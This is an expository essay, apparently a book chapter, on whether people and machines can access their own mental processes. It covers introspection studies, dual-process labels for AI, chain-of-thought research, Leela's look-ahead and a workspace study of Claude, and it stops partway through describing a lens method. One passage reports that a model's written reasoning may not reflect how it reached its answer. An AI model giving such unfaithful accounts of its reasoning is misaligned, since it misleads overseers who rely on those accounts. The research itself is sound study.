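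Researchers who train a network for practical use may be just as unsure what it has learned. In their 1992 paper, Dreyfus and Dreyfus retell what they call a legend about an army project to train a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well, even on photographs the researchers had kept out of its training, but it failed completely on a new set they took later. All the original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Testing it on the held-out photographs could not expose this because they had the same pattern.

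## Can people tell which of their own processes are inaccessible?

People's explanations don't always show which of their own processes are inaccessible. A speaker who rejects "She seems sleeping" but can't say why may still have been aware of some of the steps behind the judgement, since people sometimes fail to report steps they were aware of a minute earlier. People also sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their judgement, so a ready explanation doesn't prove that they had access to the process. Researchers have to establish that a process is inaccessible before they can use its inaccessibility as a sign of anything, and asking people for an explanation may not be enough.

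### Reasons that were not causes

Nisbett and Wilson observed that people usually have little to say about how they remembered a name, but answer fluently when asked why they like a person or a product. They ran several studies to test whether the fluent answers were accurate. In one, 52 passers-by who thought they were answering a consumer survey chose which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* reports that, from left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. The shoppers explained their choices by features of the stockings, such as their quality, and none mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

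In another of the studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "Name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent of responses. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

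Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have caused their response, not by remembering the process. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, estimated the effects from brief descriptions of the details.

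For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated almost perfectly with the actual effects (0.94), but so did the outsiders' estimates (0.98). For the other three ratings, the women's reports had little or no relation to the actual effects (correlations from −0.31 to 0.14), and the outsiders did no better or worse. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The same standard could apply to language models' accounts of themselves.

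If they are right, whether people say "I don't know" depends partly on what explanations their culture supplies. Most people have ideas about what makes stockings good, but few have any about the verb "seem". The shopper and the speaker may have equally little access to how they reached their judgements, though only the speaker admits it.

In 1978 Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear signs that the women did have access to their mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their view in a way that made it impossible to refute, and had never defined the processes that people supposedly could not report. The study was also limited because each woman read only one version of the file, so the experimenters could measure the effect of the spilled coffee on the group but not on any particular reader. A woman who accurately reported an unusual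 reaction would have seemed mistaken.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when people explain a choice with reasons that could not have been their actual reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

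People noticed the switch immediately on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including everyone who said in a later interview that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. People did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall 2010) reports a comparable result for jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half of the switches even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

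Raters who did not know which faces had been switched found the explanations for switched faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people who had chosen a blonde woman said they had preferred her because of her dark hair, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice. But a few explanations did partly reflect the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn face said they had chosen her because she smiled.

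The experiment shows that a confident and detailed explanation is poor evidence that the person had access to the process it describes. It doesn't show that people lacked access to their reasons when they chose. Someone might have consciously preferred the blonde hair, forgotten this within seconds, and then described the photograph in their hand. Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusion about the mechanism.

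### When people can report their thinking

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied to Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of how people produce verbal reports. On their theory, people can report information while they are attending to it and it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud during a task may only have to say the words already in mind or put an image into words. But when an experimenter asks about something the person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought these inferences explained why other researchers had obtained inaccurate reports.

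The timing and wording of the question matter too. After a long series of trials, people remember little of what they thought during any one trial. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages them to construct a typical method from what they recall, even if they never used exactly that method.

Ericsson and Simon wanted researchers to check what people say rather than simply trust it. Suppose someone who has solved a problem agrees that they broke it into smaller goals. They could say this without remembering anything about how they solved it. But if they immediately name particular goals that fit both the problem and other evidence of how they solved it, the report is much harder to explain unless they remember the steps. Such a report can help identify the process because the researcher can check it.

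### What a test of awareness must do

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four conditions in 2014 for a good test of whether someone was aware of an influence on a decision:

- Reliability: factors that do not affect the decision, such as a wish to make a good impression, should not affect the answers either.
- Relevance: the questions should be about the information that the person actually used.
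- Immediacy: the test should take place during the decision, if this does not disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
- Sensitivity: the person should have the best possible chance of retrieving the information, for example by seeing the same cues as during the task.

Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking study fails on relevance. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings from left to right, and they might have preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. Since the pairs were identical, this rule would lead them to the rightmost pair even though they were comparing only quality, and they would be right to give quality as their reason. Newell and Shanks compare the shoppers to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

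This explanation can't be complete. If every shopper had followed the rule and seen no differences, all of them would have chosen the rightmost pair, but only 40 per cent did. Position can also affect choices in other ways. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found a preference for the rightmost item in only one spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues describe a mock-shop experiment in which a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to use the other hand. Right-hand users took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63 per cent from the leftmost. But nobody asked the stocking shoppers how they had compared the pairs or which hand they had used, so we can't know from the study whether they could have reported either.

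*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking study, makes the related objection that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might not know that the arrangement of the stockings affected the choice, but still be well aware of comparing one pair with the next.

Forgetting can also make a process look inaccessible. Jonathan Evans and colleagues had people learn to predict how suitable job candidates were from their scores on several tests, and concluded that much of the learning was unconscious. But the participants rated the importance of each test only after 40 further trials without feedback. They also did three versions of the task in one session, with the same test labels each time, so they could easily have confused the versions. David Lagnado and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people after every prediction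 how much they had relied on each cue. The ratings agreed well with the cues' influence on people's predictions, and giving them did not change the accuracy of the predictions.

People sometimes seem unaware of how they make decisions because of the way the experimenter asks. Clare Harries and colleagues had doctors decide whether to prescribe a drug to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level, and worked out from the decisions how much weight each doctor gave each fact. In studies of this kind, the weights people say they use often fit their decisions poorly. But ten months later, the doctors saw charts of 12 sets of weights and picked the three most like their own. Their picks included the right one 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So some of them could recognise a pattern they might not have been able to describe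 in numbers.

People may also keep quiet out of caution. Suppose two people in an artificial-grammar experiment both suspect that strings never end in P. When the experimenter asks what the rules are, one mentions the hunch, while the other, who does not want to be wrong, says "I don't know". They have access to the same information but differ in how certain they need to be before reporting it. To reduce this problem, some researchers have people bet on their answers, so that even a hunch is worth acting on. Caution can affect denials too. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

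Newell and Shanks reviewed several areas of research with these conditions in mind and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* (2014), a commentary published with their article, replies that people can know what influenced a decision even if this knowledge was not conscious, or played no part, when they made the decision. Shanks and Newell's response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, rejects the assumption that all decision making is unconscious unless proven otherwise.

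If researchers ask participants the wrong question, or ask it too late, the answers are not good evidence that a process was inaccessible, but they don't show that it was accessible either. Such cases belong in neither group, and they may include many of the best-known examples of inaccessible processes.

### Implicit attitudes

In research on implicit attitudes, many psychologists called the attitudes unconscious before testing whether they were. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can with two keys. They might use one key for both young faces and pleasant words and the other for old faces and unpleasant words, and then swap the pairings. Someone who is faster with the first arrangement gets a score that indicates a preference for the young. These scores often differ from what people say about their attitudes, and many psychologists took this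 to mean that the test measured attitudes people were unaware of.

But people might know about an attitude and prefer not to admit it. Their test scores agree less well with what they say when they are more strongly motivated to avoid appearing biased. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues tested people's awareness more directly by asking them to predict their scores before they took tests about five pairs of social groups. The predictions were quite accurate.

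In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined the results of 17 replications. They correlated each person's five predictions with that person's five scores, and the correlation averaged 0.56 after a statistical correction. It was higher in the laboratory (0.61) than online (0.37), and higher among students (0.60) than among the general public (0.36). All 17 replications supported the original finding, though Hahn had conducted or closely supervised each one. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the result to other implicit measures and other ways of making the predictions.

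People's predictions can correlate well with their scores and still be inaccurate. Someone who predicts scores of 1, 2 and 3 and then gets 2, 4 and 6 has a perfect correlation but has underestimated every score. Goedderz (2023) notes that participants systematically underestimated and mislabeled their results, and that the results often surprise people. People seem to know which groups they react to more negatively, but not how strong a reaction their scores will indicate or how the results will be labeled.

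The predictions might also come from general knowledge rather than from access to the attitudes. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* points out that earlier tests used targets people already know a good deal about, such as racial groups. Anyone who knows which groups their society looks down on could make a reasonable guess about their own scores. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses because of the same worry. Goedderz and colleagues report that people's predictions reflected more than knowledge of the usual pattern, but tests with unfamiliar targets would better rule out such guessing.

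Even if people have full access to their implicit attitudes, this would not show how those attitudes arise. On the traditional view, they are associations, formed when a group repeatedly appears alongside something good or bad. The psychologist Jan De Houwer argues that they depend on propositions, which can specify *how* two things are related. Mandelbaum defended a similar view in 2016, partly on the basis of experiments showing that people tend to like a stranger more after learning that the stranger is disliked by someone they dislike, as if they had inferred that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. If attitudes simply spread by association, the connection to a disliked person should make them like the stranger less.

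Defenders of association can reply that people first make this inference and then store its result as an association. Only experiments that vary what people learn about the relation and measure how their attitudes change can settle the matter. People's ability to predict their scores doesn't help settle it, because both an association and a proposition could produce a reaction that the person notices.

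### Is anyone ever aware of a mental process?

Some psychologists have denied the distinction suggested so far between accessible and inaccessible processes. George Miller wrote in 1962 that what comes to mind unprompted is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". Ulric Neisser said the same about perception and suggested that it might hold for higher mental processes too. Writers often associate the strongest version of this view, that nobody is ever aware of any mental process, with the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley.

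If the strongest version is true, every process is inaccessible, whatever its kind. The probability of inaccessibility would be 1 for both intuition and deliberation, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and inaccessibility could not distinguish them. The same would hold for any other two kinds of process. Deliberation would seem more accessible only because it produces more intermediate results.

Mental long multiplication is a good test case because it is among the most deliberate kinds of thinking. To multiply 47 by 38, someone might multiply 47 by 30 to get 1,410, then 47 by 8 to get 376, and add the two to get 1,786. They can report these numbers, their order, and the plan they followed. They may also report that they got 376 by adding 320 and 56, but, as with 17 × 6, they probably can't say how they got 56 from 8 times 7.

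The argument is right about the smallest steps. Nisbett and Wilson warn that people easily mistake intermediate results for the process that produced them. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but that doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

However, the intermediate results a person reports for a multiplication can also be evidence of which algorithm they used. Another person might multiply 47 by 40 to get 1,880, then subtract twice 47, or 94, and also reach 1,786. The two people get the same answer but report different algorithms, and other evidence, such as their errors, can show whether the reports are accurate. If the first person forgets to carry the 5 from 56, they will get 326 instead of 376 and a final answer of 1,736. If the second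 person adds 94 instead of subtracting it, they will get 1,974. Specific reports that fit a person's errors are the kind of evidence that Ericsson and Simon recommend.

A defender of the argument could insist that knowing a series of results, and even the plan behind them, isn't the same as being aware of the process. The disagreement is then largely about the word "process", which Smith and Miller complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined. The person has access to most of the main stages of the multiplication, but can't report any stages in recalling a maiden name that comes to mind immediately. The strong argument therefore doesn't show that deliberate and intuitive thought are alike in every respect.

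The comparison shows whether a person's thinking passed through stages that they could hold in mind, which is close to what dual-process theorists mean by using working memory. It shows much less about how each stage led to the next. Ericsson and Simon add that a process tends to become automatic with repetition, and its reportable stages may disappear. Someone who instantly says that 12 times 15 is 180 may be remembering the answer, or may have practised the calculation until they no longer notice its steps. They would have nothing to report in either case, but an experimenter could test which it was by giving them problems they had never seen, whose answers they could not be remembering.

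## What does the sign say about a machine that may not be conscious?

A researcher who asks whether one of a person's processes is inaccessible can take it for granted that the person is conscious. A machine may not be, and then the sign fails before anyone has asked the machine a single question. The argument is short:

1. A process can be accessible to consciousness only if it takes place in a conscious system.
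2. This machine is not conscious.
3. So every process in it is inaccessible to consciousness, whatever the process does.
4. So the probability of inaccessibility is 1 for every kind of process, and the likelihood ratio between any two kinds is exactly 1.

"Conscious" here refers to subjective experience, not to functional access.

The view that nobody is ever aware of any mental process also leads to a ratio of 1, but people can report the stages of a long multiplication, which gives us some reason to doubt that view. The argument about the machine isn't open to a similar doubt. Anyone who accepts its first two steps has to accept the ratio.

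### Three machines in one class

A traditional chess program searches through its legal moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, scores the positions at the end of each sequence, and picks the move that leads to the best result it can force. An automated theorem prover starts from axioms and applies rules of inference until it derives the target statement. An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a label such as "cat".

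If none of these machines is conscious, all three processes are inaccessible to consciousness, so a researcher can't use inaccessibility to distinguish them from each other or from the workings of a pocket calculator. A researcher who took inaccessibility as a sign of intuition would have to count the theorem prover as intuitive, though it only applies explicit rules one step at a time.

Mixing people and machines in one sample can hide the problem. If all the deliberate processes in the sample come from people who can describe them, and all the associative ones come from networks without consciousness, inaccessibility will separate the two kinds perfectly. But it will do so only because it shows which systems are conscious, and it would not help distinguish two processes in the same network.

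The cognitive scientist Ron Sun argues that large language models resemble human intuition, and he counts lack of consciousness among the similarities. *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (Sun, 2024) lists the traits of each. Both are associative and use statistical patterns. Both lists also include "not conscious", but the phrase means different things in them. A person's intuitive processes are unconscious, but the person also has conscious ones, whereas a language model, on Sun's view, has no conscious processes at all. The chess program and the theorem prover presumably lack consciousness too, so this trait doesn't show that language models are more like intuition than those programs are. Sun has better evidence, such as an experiment in which a model, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable.

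### If nobody knows whether the machine is conscious

The second step of the argument is controversial. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (McClelland, 2024) describes two main camps. Functionalists hold that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, whether in a brain or on silicon chips. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information is conscious when the system broadcasts it to many specialised subsystems. If functionalists are right, a suitable machine could have both conscious and unconscious processes, and the sign might distinguish between kinds of process in it. Researchers would still need to measure how often each kind was inaccessible in machines of that type.

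On biological views, consciousness depends on how a living body realises its processes, and a computer can only simulate it. The ratio would then be 1 for every conventional AI system. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) counts Block among the prominent sceptics about conscious AI. A sceptic could use Block's own distinction to say that a machine has access to some of its information but no experiences.

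McClelland argues that the evidence supports neither side. Studies of people may show that broadcast information is conscious in living organisms, but not whether broadcasting is enough by itself or works only in something alive. An agnostic therefore can't say whether a process in such a machine is accessible to consciousness, and has no observation to put into Bayes' theorem. McClelland is agnostic only about sophisticated future systems, and thinks doubts that current AI is conscious are well founded. Schwitzgebel expects that people will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious machines before anyone knows which view is right.

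Even someone who assigns a probability to consciousness gains little from the sign. Let *c* be the probability that a machine is conscious, and assume that this doesn't depend on which kind of process produced the output. The invented rates used earlier, on which 95 per cent of A processes and 10 per cent of B processes are inaccessible, now apply only if the machine is conscious. If it isn't, all its processes are inaccessible. So:

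P(inaccessible | A) = (1 − c) + 0.95c

P(inaccessible | B) = (1 − c) + 0.10c

Schwitzgebel reports that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the probability of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent. If we use that figure for *c*, the two probabilities are 0.9875 and 0.775, and their ratio is about 1.27. Learning that a process is inaccessible then raises the probability of A from 0.50 to only 0.56, compared with 0.90 for a system known to be conscious. It also raises the probability that the machine is not conscious from 0.75 to 0.85, so the finding is stronger evidence that the machine is not conscious than it is for A.

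The calculation assumes we know that the process is inaccessible to the machine's consciousness. The machine's failure to report the steps would not show this, for the same reasons as in people. A fluent report would not show that the process is accessible either, because a machine without experiences could produce one.

### A functional stand-in for consciousness

We can avoid the question of experience by asking only about functional access, which researchers can test for. They have proposed a candidate for it in language models, the J-space, which is a small set of internal representations that a model is poised to put into words. Some of a machine's processes could be functionally accessible and others not, so the ratio need not be 1.

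However, researchers could not assume that what they know about people also applies to machines. In people, access to the stages of a calculation seems to go with holding them in working memory, and it may fade with practice, so inaccessibility might be some evidence of the kind of process that produced an answer. In a conventional program, such as the earlier one that multiplies 17 × 6, access depends largely on what the programmer decided to make available. If a survey of chess programs found that 70 per cent of searches were accessible, the figure would mostly reflect programmers' habits. A trained network is different because nobody decides in detail what it will be able to report, but its training could still create connections between access and process that don't exist in people.

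The stand-in also leaves out consciousness, which some theories treat as essential. Some philosophers think an intuition is a conscious state in which something seems true. On that view, a machine's inability to report how it reached an answer doesn't show that it had an intuition. Smithies's account of belief requires a disposition to conscious judgement, so it would not apply to an unconscious machine.

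It is also unclear which ability should stand in for consciousness, since a system can have one of report, reasoning and control without the others. A program might save every step of its search to a file it never reads. In one sense it has reported the steps, but it can't use the report to find a mistake or change its plan.

### Opaque, unwritten or unavailable

When people call a machine's processing hidden, they may mean that human observers can't follow it, that the machine doesn't write it out, or that the machine can't use information about it. A pocket calculator's addition is hidden in only the last two senses. Its engineers understand exactly how it adds, but it doesn't display the digit it carries from one column to the next, and it can't use that digit for anything except adding the next column.

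*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes language models that reason with internal states, which are long lists of numbers, rather than writing each step in words. A model can keep and revise these states and explore several possible solutions at once. People may find the states very hard to interpret, but the model can use them in later steps. The lack of written reasoning therefore doesn't show that the information is unavailable to the model.

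Written text can also give a false impression of access. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes several experiments on chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. When the laboratory of computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati replaced a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text, the model performed no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. In a study of openly available reasoning models, between 30 and 60 per cent of the written steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In such cases, the intermediate text may not be an account of how the model reached its answer.

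Bas and Dörfler (2024), in *Can AI have intuition?*, use a fact about observers to reach a conclusion about AI systems. They list six features of intuition and conclude that AI has none of them: it is rapid, independent of logic, tacit, concerned with the whole picture, accompanied by certainty, and spontaneous. They write that human intuition is tacit because people can describe the result but not how they arrived at it. They accept that AI systems can be "black boxes", but only because there are too many steps, weights and connections to trace a particular output in practice. They conclude that AI is not tacit because we understand how the inference works and could trace any output in principle.

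They are right that a process isn't tacit just because outsiders find it hard to trace. But their account of human intuition concerns what the person can explain, while their argument about AI concerns what *we* can understand. If neuroscientists discovered exactly how the brain detects the fault in "She seems sleeping", a speaker who had never heard of the discovery would be no better able to explain the judgement. Likewise, an engineer's complete record of a network's calculations doesn't give the network access to them.

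Bas and Dörfler say they use "tacit" in an epistemological sense, meaning that nobody understands how the leap to an answer happens. By that definition, a nurse's intuition would stop being tacit as soon as scientists understood it, even if the nurse noticed no difference. The understanding they attribute to engineers is also limited, because engineers can list every multiplication in a network and still not know whether the network is retrieving an answer or working one out.

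Bas and Dörfler's claim about speed raises a similar difficulty. They say that intuition is rapid because it bypasses the steps, whereas a computer carries out its steps quickly. But a person who notices no steps can't tell whether there were none or they were inaccessible. In Reverberi's experiment, people apparently drew a simple inference from a premise they had not noticed. AI may still lack intuition for one of Bas and Dörfler's other reasons, such as its inability to begin without a command. But whether engineers understand a system is irrelevant to what is available to that system.

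### Calling neural networks "System 1"

Many AI researchers nevertheless use the vocabulary of dual-process theory for machines. In an influential proposal, *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) use driving to illustrate the difference between unconscious and conscious processing in people. Someone driving home along a familiar road can chat to a passenger, but has to stop talking and think if the road is closed. They argue that the neural networks of the time coped well with situations like those in their training but badly with unfamiliar ones, and that designs inspired by conscious processing could help.

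In one such design, specialised modules work in parallel and compete for a shared workspace. The workspace holds only a few items at a time and sends them to all the modules, so the system has to solve a hard problem in a series of steps. Goyal and Bengio also wanted networks to store knowledge in separate pieces and recombine them in new ways. Engineers can build such a network and test it on unfamiliar problems without deciding whether it is conscious, because the proposal specifies what the processing should do.

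But Goyal and Bengio also link this kind of processing to what people can put into words, and System 1 to knowledge that is hard to verbalise. These features need not occur together in a machine. A network might have a narrow workspace but be unable to describe its contents, or it might describe its steps fluently but fail on every unfamiliar problem. Goyal and Bengio also note that deliberate thought in people relies heavily on unconscious processing, including to suggest possible solutions.

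Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, applied the labels to experiments. They gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, new versions of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In one type of puzzle, something doubles every day and fills a space in 60 days, and the question is when the space was half full. The answer is 59 days, but 30 is tempting. The results for all 150 puzzles were:

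| | Correct | Tempting but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Because the ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning and the older models did not, Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether written reasoning affected the answers. When they told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 per cent and its tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent, although many of its calculations went wrong in other ways. When they told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer, the models stopped writing out their reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, while ChatGPT-4 fell from 95 to 88 per cent correct.

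These results show that writing out reasoning could improve the answers, but they don't show what happened when a model wrote out none. Hagendorff and colleagues argued that language models had no built-in means of deliberating internally, so their tempting answers "can only stem from a system-1-like process". When the ChatGPT models answered correctly without written reasoning, the researchers credited them with well-developed intuitions. On this view, every answer given without written reasoning comes from System 1, whether it is right or wrong, so no result of the short-answer test could have counted against the label.

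In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) criticise a related inference, which they call the redescription fallacy: because developers first train language models to predict the next word, predicting words is all the models do. Training a network to predict words doesn't determine how it predicts them. Similarly, the fact that a model produces one word at a time doesn't show that nothing like deliberation happens inside it.

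An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), contained better evidence about the process. In one puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. GPT-3 gave the price of the rice cooker as $160, as if it had subtracted 40 from 200. The right answer is $80. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed "more than" from puzzles of this type, the model got all of them right. It also got 98 per cent of the doubling puzzles right once they no longer mentioned doubling.

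These changes made the puzzles easier, so the new answers alone don't reveal the method. But together with the errors on the original puzzles, they suggest that the model was doing simple subtraction or division in both cases. Hagendorff and Fabi inferred this from which puzzles the model got wrong, and could have done so even if the model had written an explanation every time.

### How researchers use and dispute the label now

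The label remains popular. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey, uses "System 1" for basic language models and "System 2" for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses two conflicting criteria. It describes a model as fast and System 1 when it answers directly, and as slow and System 2 when it works step by step. But it also assigns neural networks in general to System 1, and symbolic tools, such as a calculator the model can call, to System 2. A neural network that writes out its steps would then be System 2 by the first criterion and System 1 by the second.

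*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) adds evidence from behaviour by examining whether AI agents that operate software on a screen are vulnerable to nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer a choice. It likens settings without extended reasoning to System 1, and suggests that reasoning may change how nudges influence an agent rather than prevent that influence. Such findings can show what an agent responds to, but not what kind of process produced its choice, because people are also open to influence when they deliberate.

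Other researchers doubt that the labels describe mechanisms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses one of the labels in its title, but repeats the objection that speed, consciousness and effort do not always occur together in experiments on people. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls the distinction a useful metaphor but not a model of how a mind is built. It still describes most current AI systems as powerful "System 1 engines", but accepts that reasoning models can now deliberate without outside prompting. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) defends the phrase "System 2 Thinking" partly because outsiders can easily understand it, but concedes that psychologists may mean much more by it than extra computation.

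The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such names in 1976. According to Quanta Magazine, he advised programmers who had called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) finds a recent example in the paper that popularized chain of thought. That paper left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that chain-of-thought prompting "elicits reasoning".

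The label "System 2" could mislead as much as "System 1". Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that even reasoning models rely on what he calls approximate retrieval, in which the text already written helps to bring up a suitable continuation, much as muttering to oneself can jog the memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's general-purpose reasoning model, which solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, reasons as a human would. Both agree that these models solve hard problems and write long chains of thought, so neither fact can settle who is right about the process.

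### What happens when a model writes nothing

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, tested how much models can work out without writing by having them show their solution to a problem only through the language of their reply. A prompt might tell the model to reply in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller, and then ask an unrelated question. The model therefore had to solve the problem before writing its first word. GPT-4.5, the best of the 18 models tested, chose the right language on about 75 per cent of 4,000 such items.

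The correct language was never English, so a model that always kept to the language of the prompt would have scored zero. In a smaller test where English was always correct, the models averaged 86.5 per cent, which makes it unlikely that they had learned to switch languages whenever they saw such a prompt. A fixed habit can't easily explain a good score on both tests, but a weak model could have done well on the second just by staying in English. Hagendorff and Fabi also say they can't rule out other shortcuts.

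Newer models can do more without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that without it, GPT-5.5 has about an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people roughly three minutes. Some of the questions tested factual recall, so this result doesn't show how much of the unwritten processing was reasoning either.

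*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inner workings of Leela Chess Zero's neural network and reports evidence that it has learned to look ahead. Leela normally combines this network with a separate search program, but the experiments studied the network alone. It takes in a position, passes it through 15 layers once, and gives a probability for each legal move, without writing anything or playing out moves on a board. By the usual criteria this is a clear case of System 1, so one might have expected the network to rely on familiar patterns, like Simon's chess masters.

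Jenner and colleagues found that the network was looking ahead, at least in the difficult puzzles they chose, all of which it had solved. They replaced its internal activity for a single square with the activity from a slightly different position. Doing this to the square where the network's next piece should land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on the current move, equivalent on average to reducing the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 per cent. A simple decoder could also read that future move from the network's activity 92 per cent of the time.

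*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the network favoured the winning move in a middle layer but output a different one. Its look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the later layers gave increasing weight to safe play, and most of the winning moves involved sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to weaken this bias, it found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A single silent pass through the network thus contained both a calculation of future moves and a learned bias that could override it.

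## Is there anything in a language model that works like conscious access?

Leela's network used its look-ahead to choose a chess move, but it could not describe the look-ahead or use it for anything else. A language model can at least answer questions about what it is doing, so it may have functional access to some of its internal contents but not to others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present evidence for this division in Claude, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic. They identify a small set of representations, the J-space, that the models can report and use in reasoning, and they find that much more processing happens without it. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

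### Global workspace theory

The study takes its idea of a workspace from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Most of what they do is unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which sends it to all the processors. Someone who consciously sees a dog can name it, remember it and decide to cross the road, because the systems that do these things all receive the same information. The workspace can hold very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

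In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the study, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the version of the theory they helped develop. In the brain, neurons with long connections amplify information and spread it. They call this ignition, and it happens suddenly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears. Activity from a weaker stimulus stays local and soon dies away. When a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, ignition happens on some trials and the activity dies away on the rest, with little in between.

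Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is just its entering the workspace. Someone who accepts Block's distinction could agree that this explains access but still ask whether it explains experience. The workspace theory predicts that well-practised operations can run without the workspace, but that reporting a content or combining it with others in a new way requires it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

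A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, which its layers update in turn. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it is likely to write next. The lists in the middle layers also contain information, but people can't read it directly.

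The Jacobian lens translates a middle-layer activation into the words that it would, on average, dispose the model to say. Gurnee and colleagues construct and use it as follows:

1. They take the activation *h* at one layer and one position in a text. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in it would change the final-layer activation, both at that position and at later ones. The resulting table of effects is a Jacobian matrix.
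2. They do this for many positions in a thousand texts and average the tables. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. When the model processes a new text, they multiply its activation at that layer by J, and then apply the model's own procedure for turning a final activation into token scores.
4. They rank the tokens by score. The top few are the readout.

In symbols:

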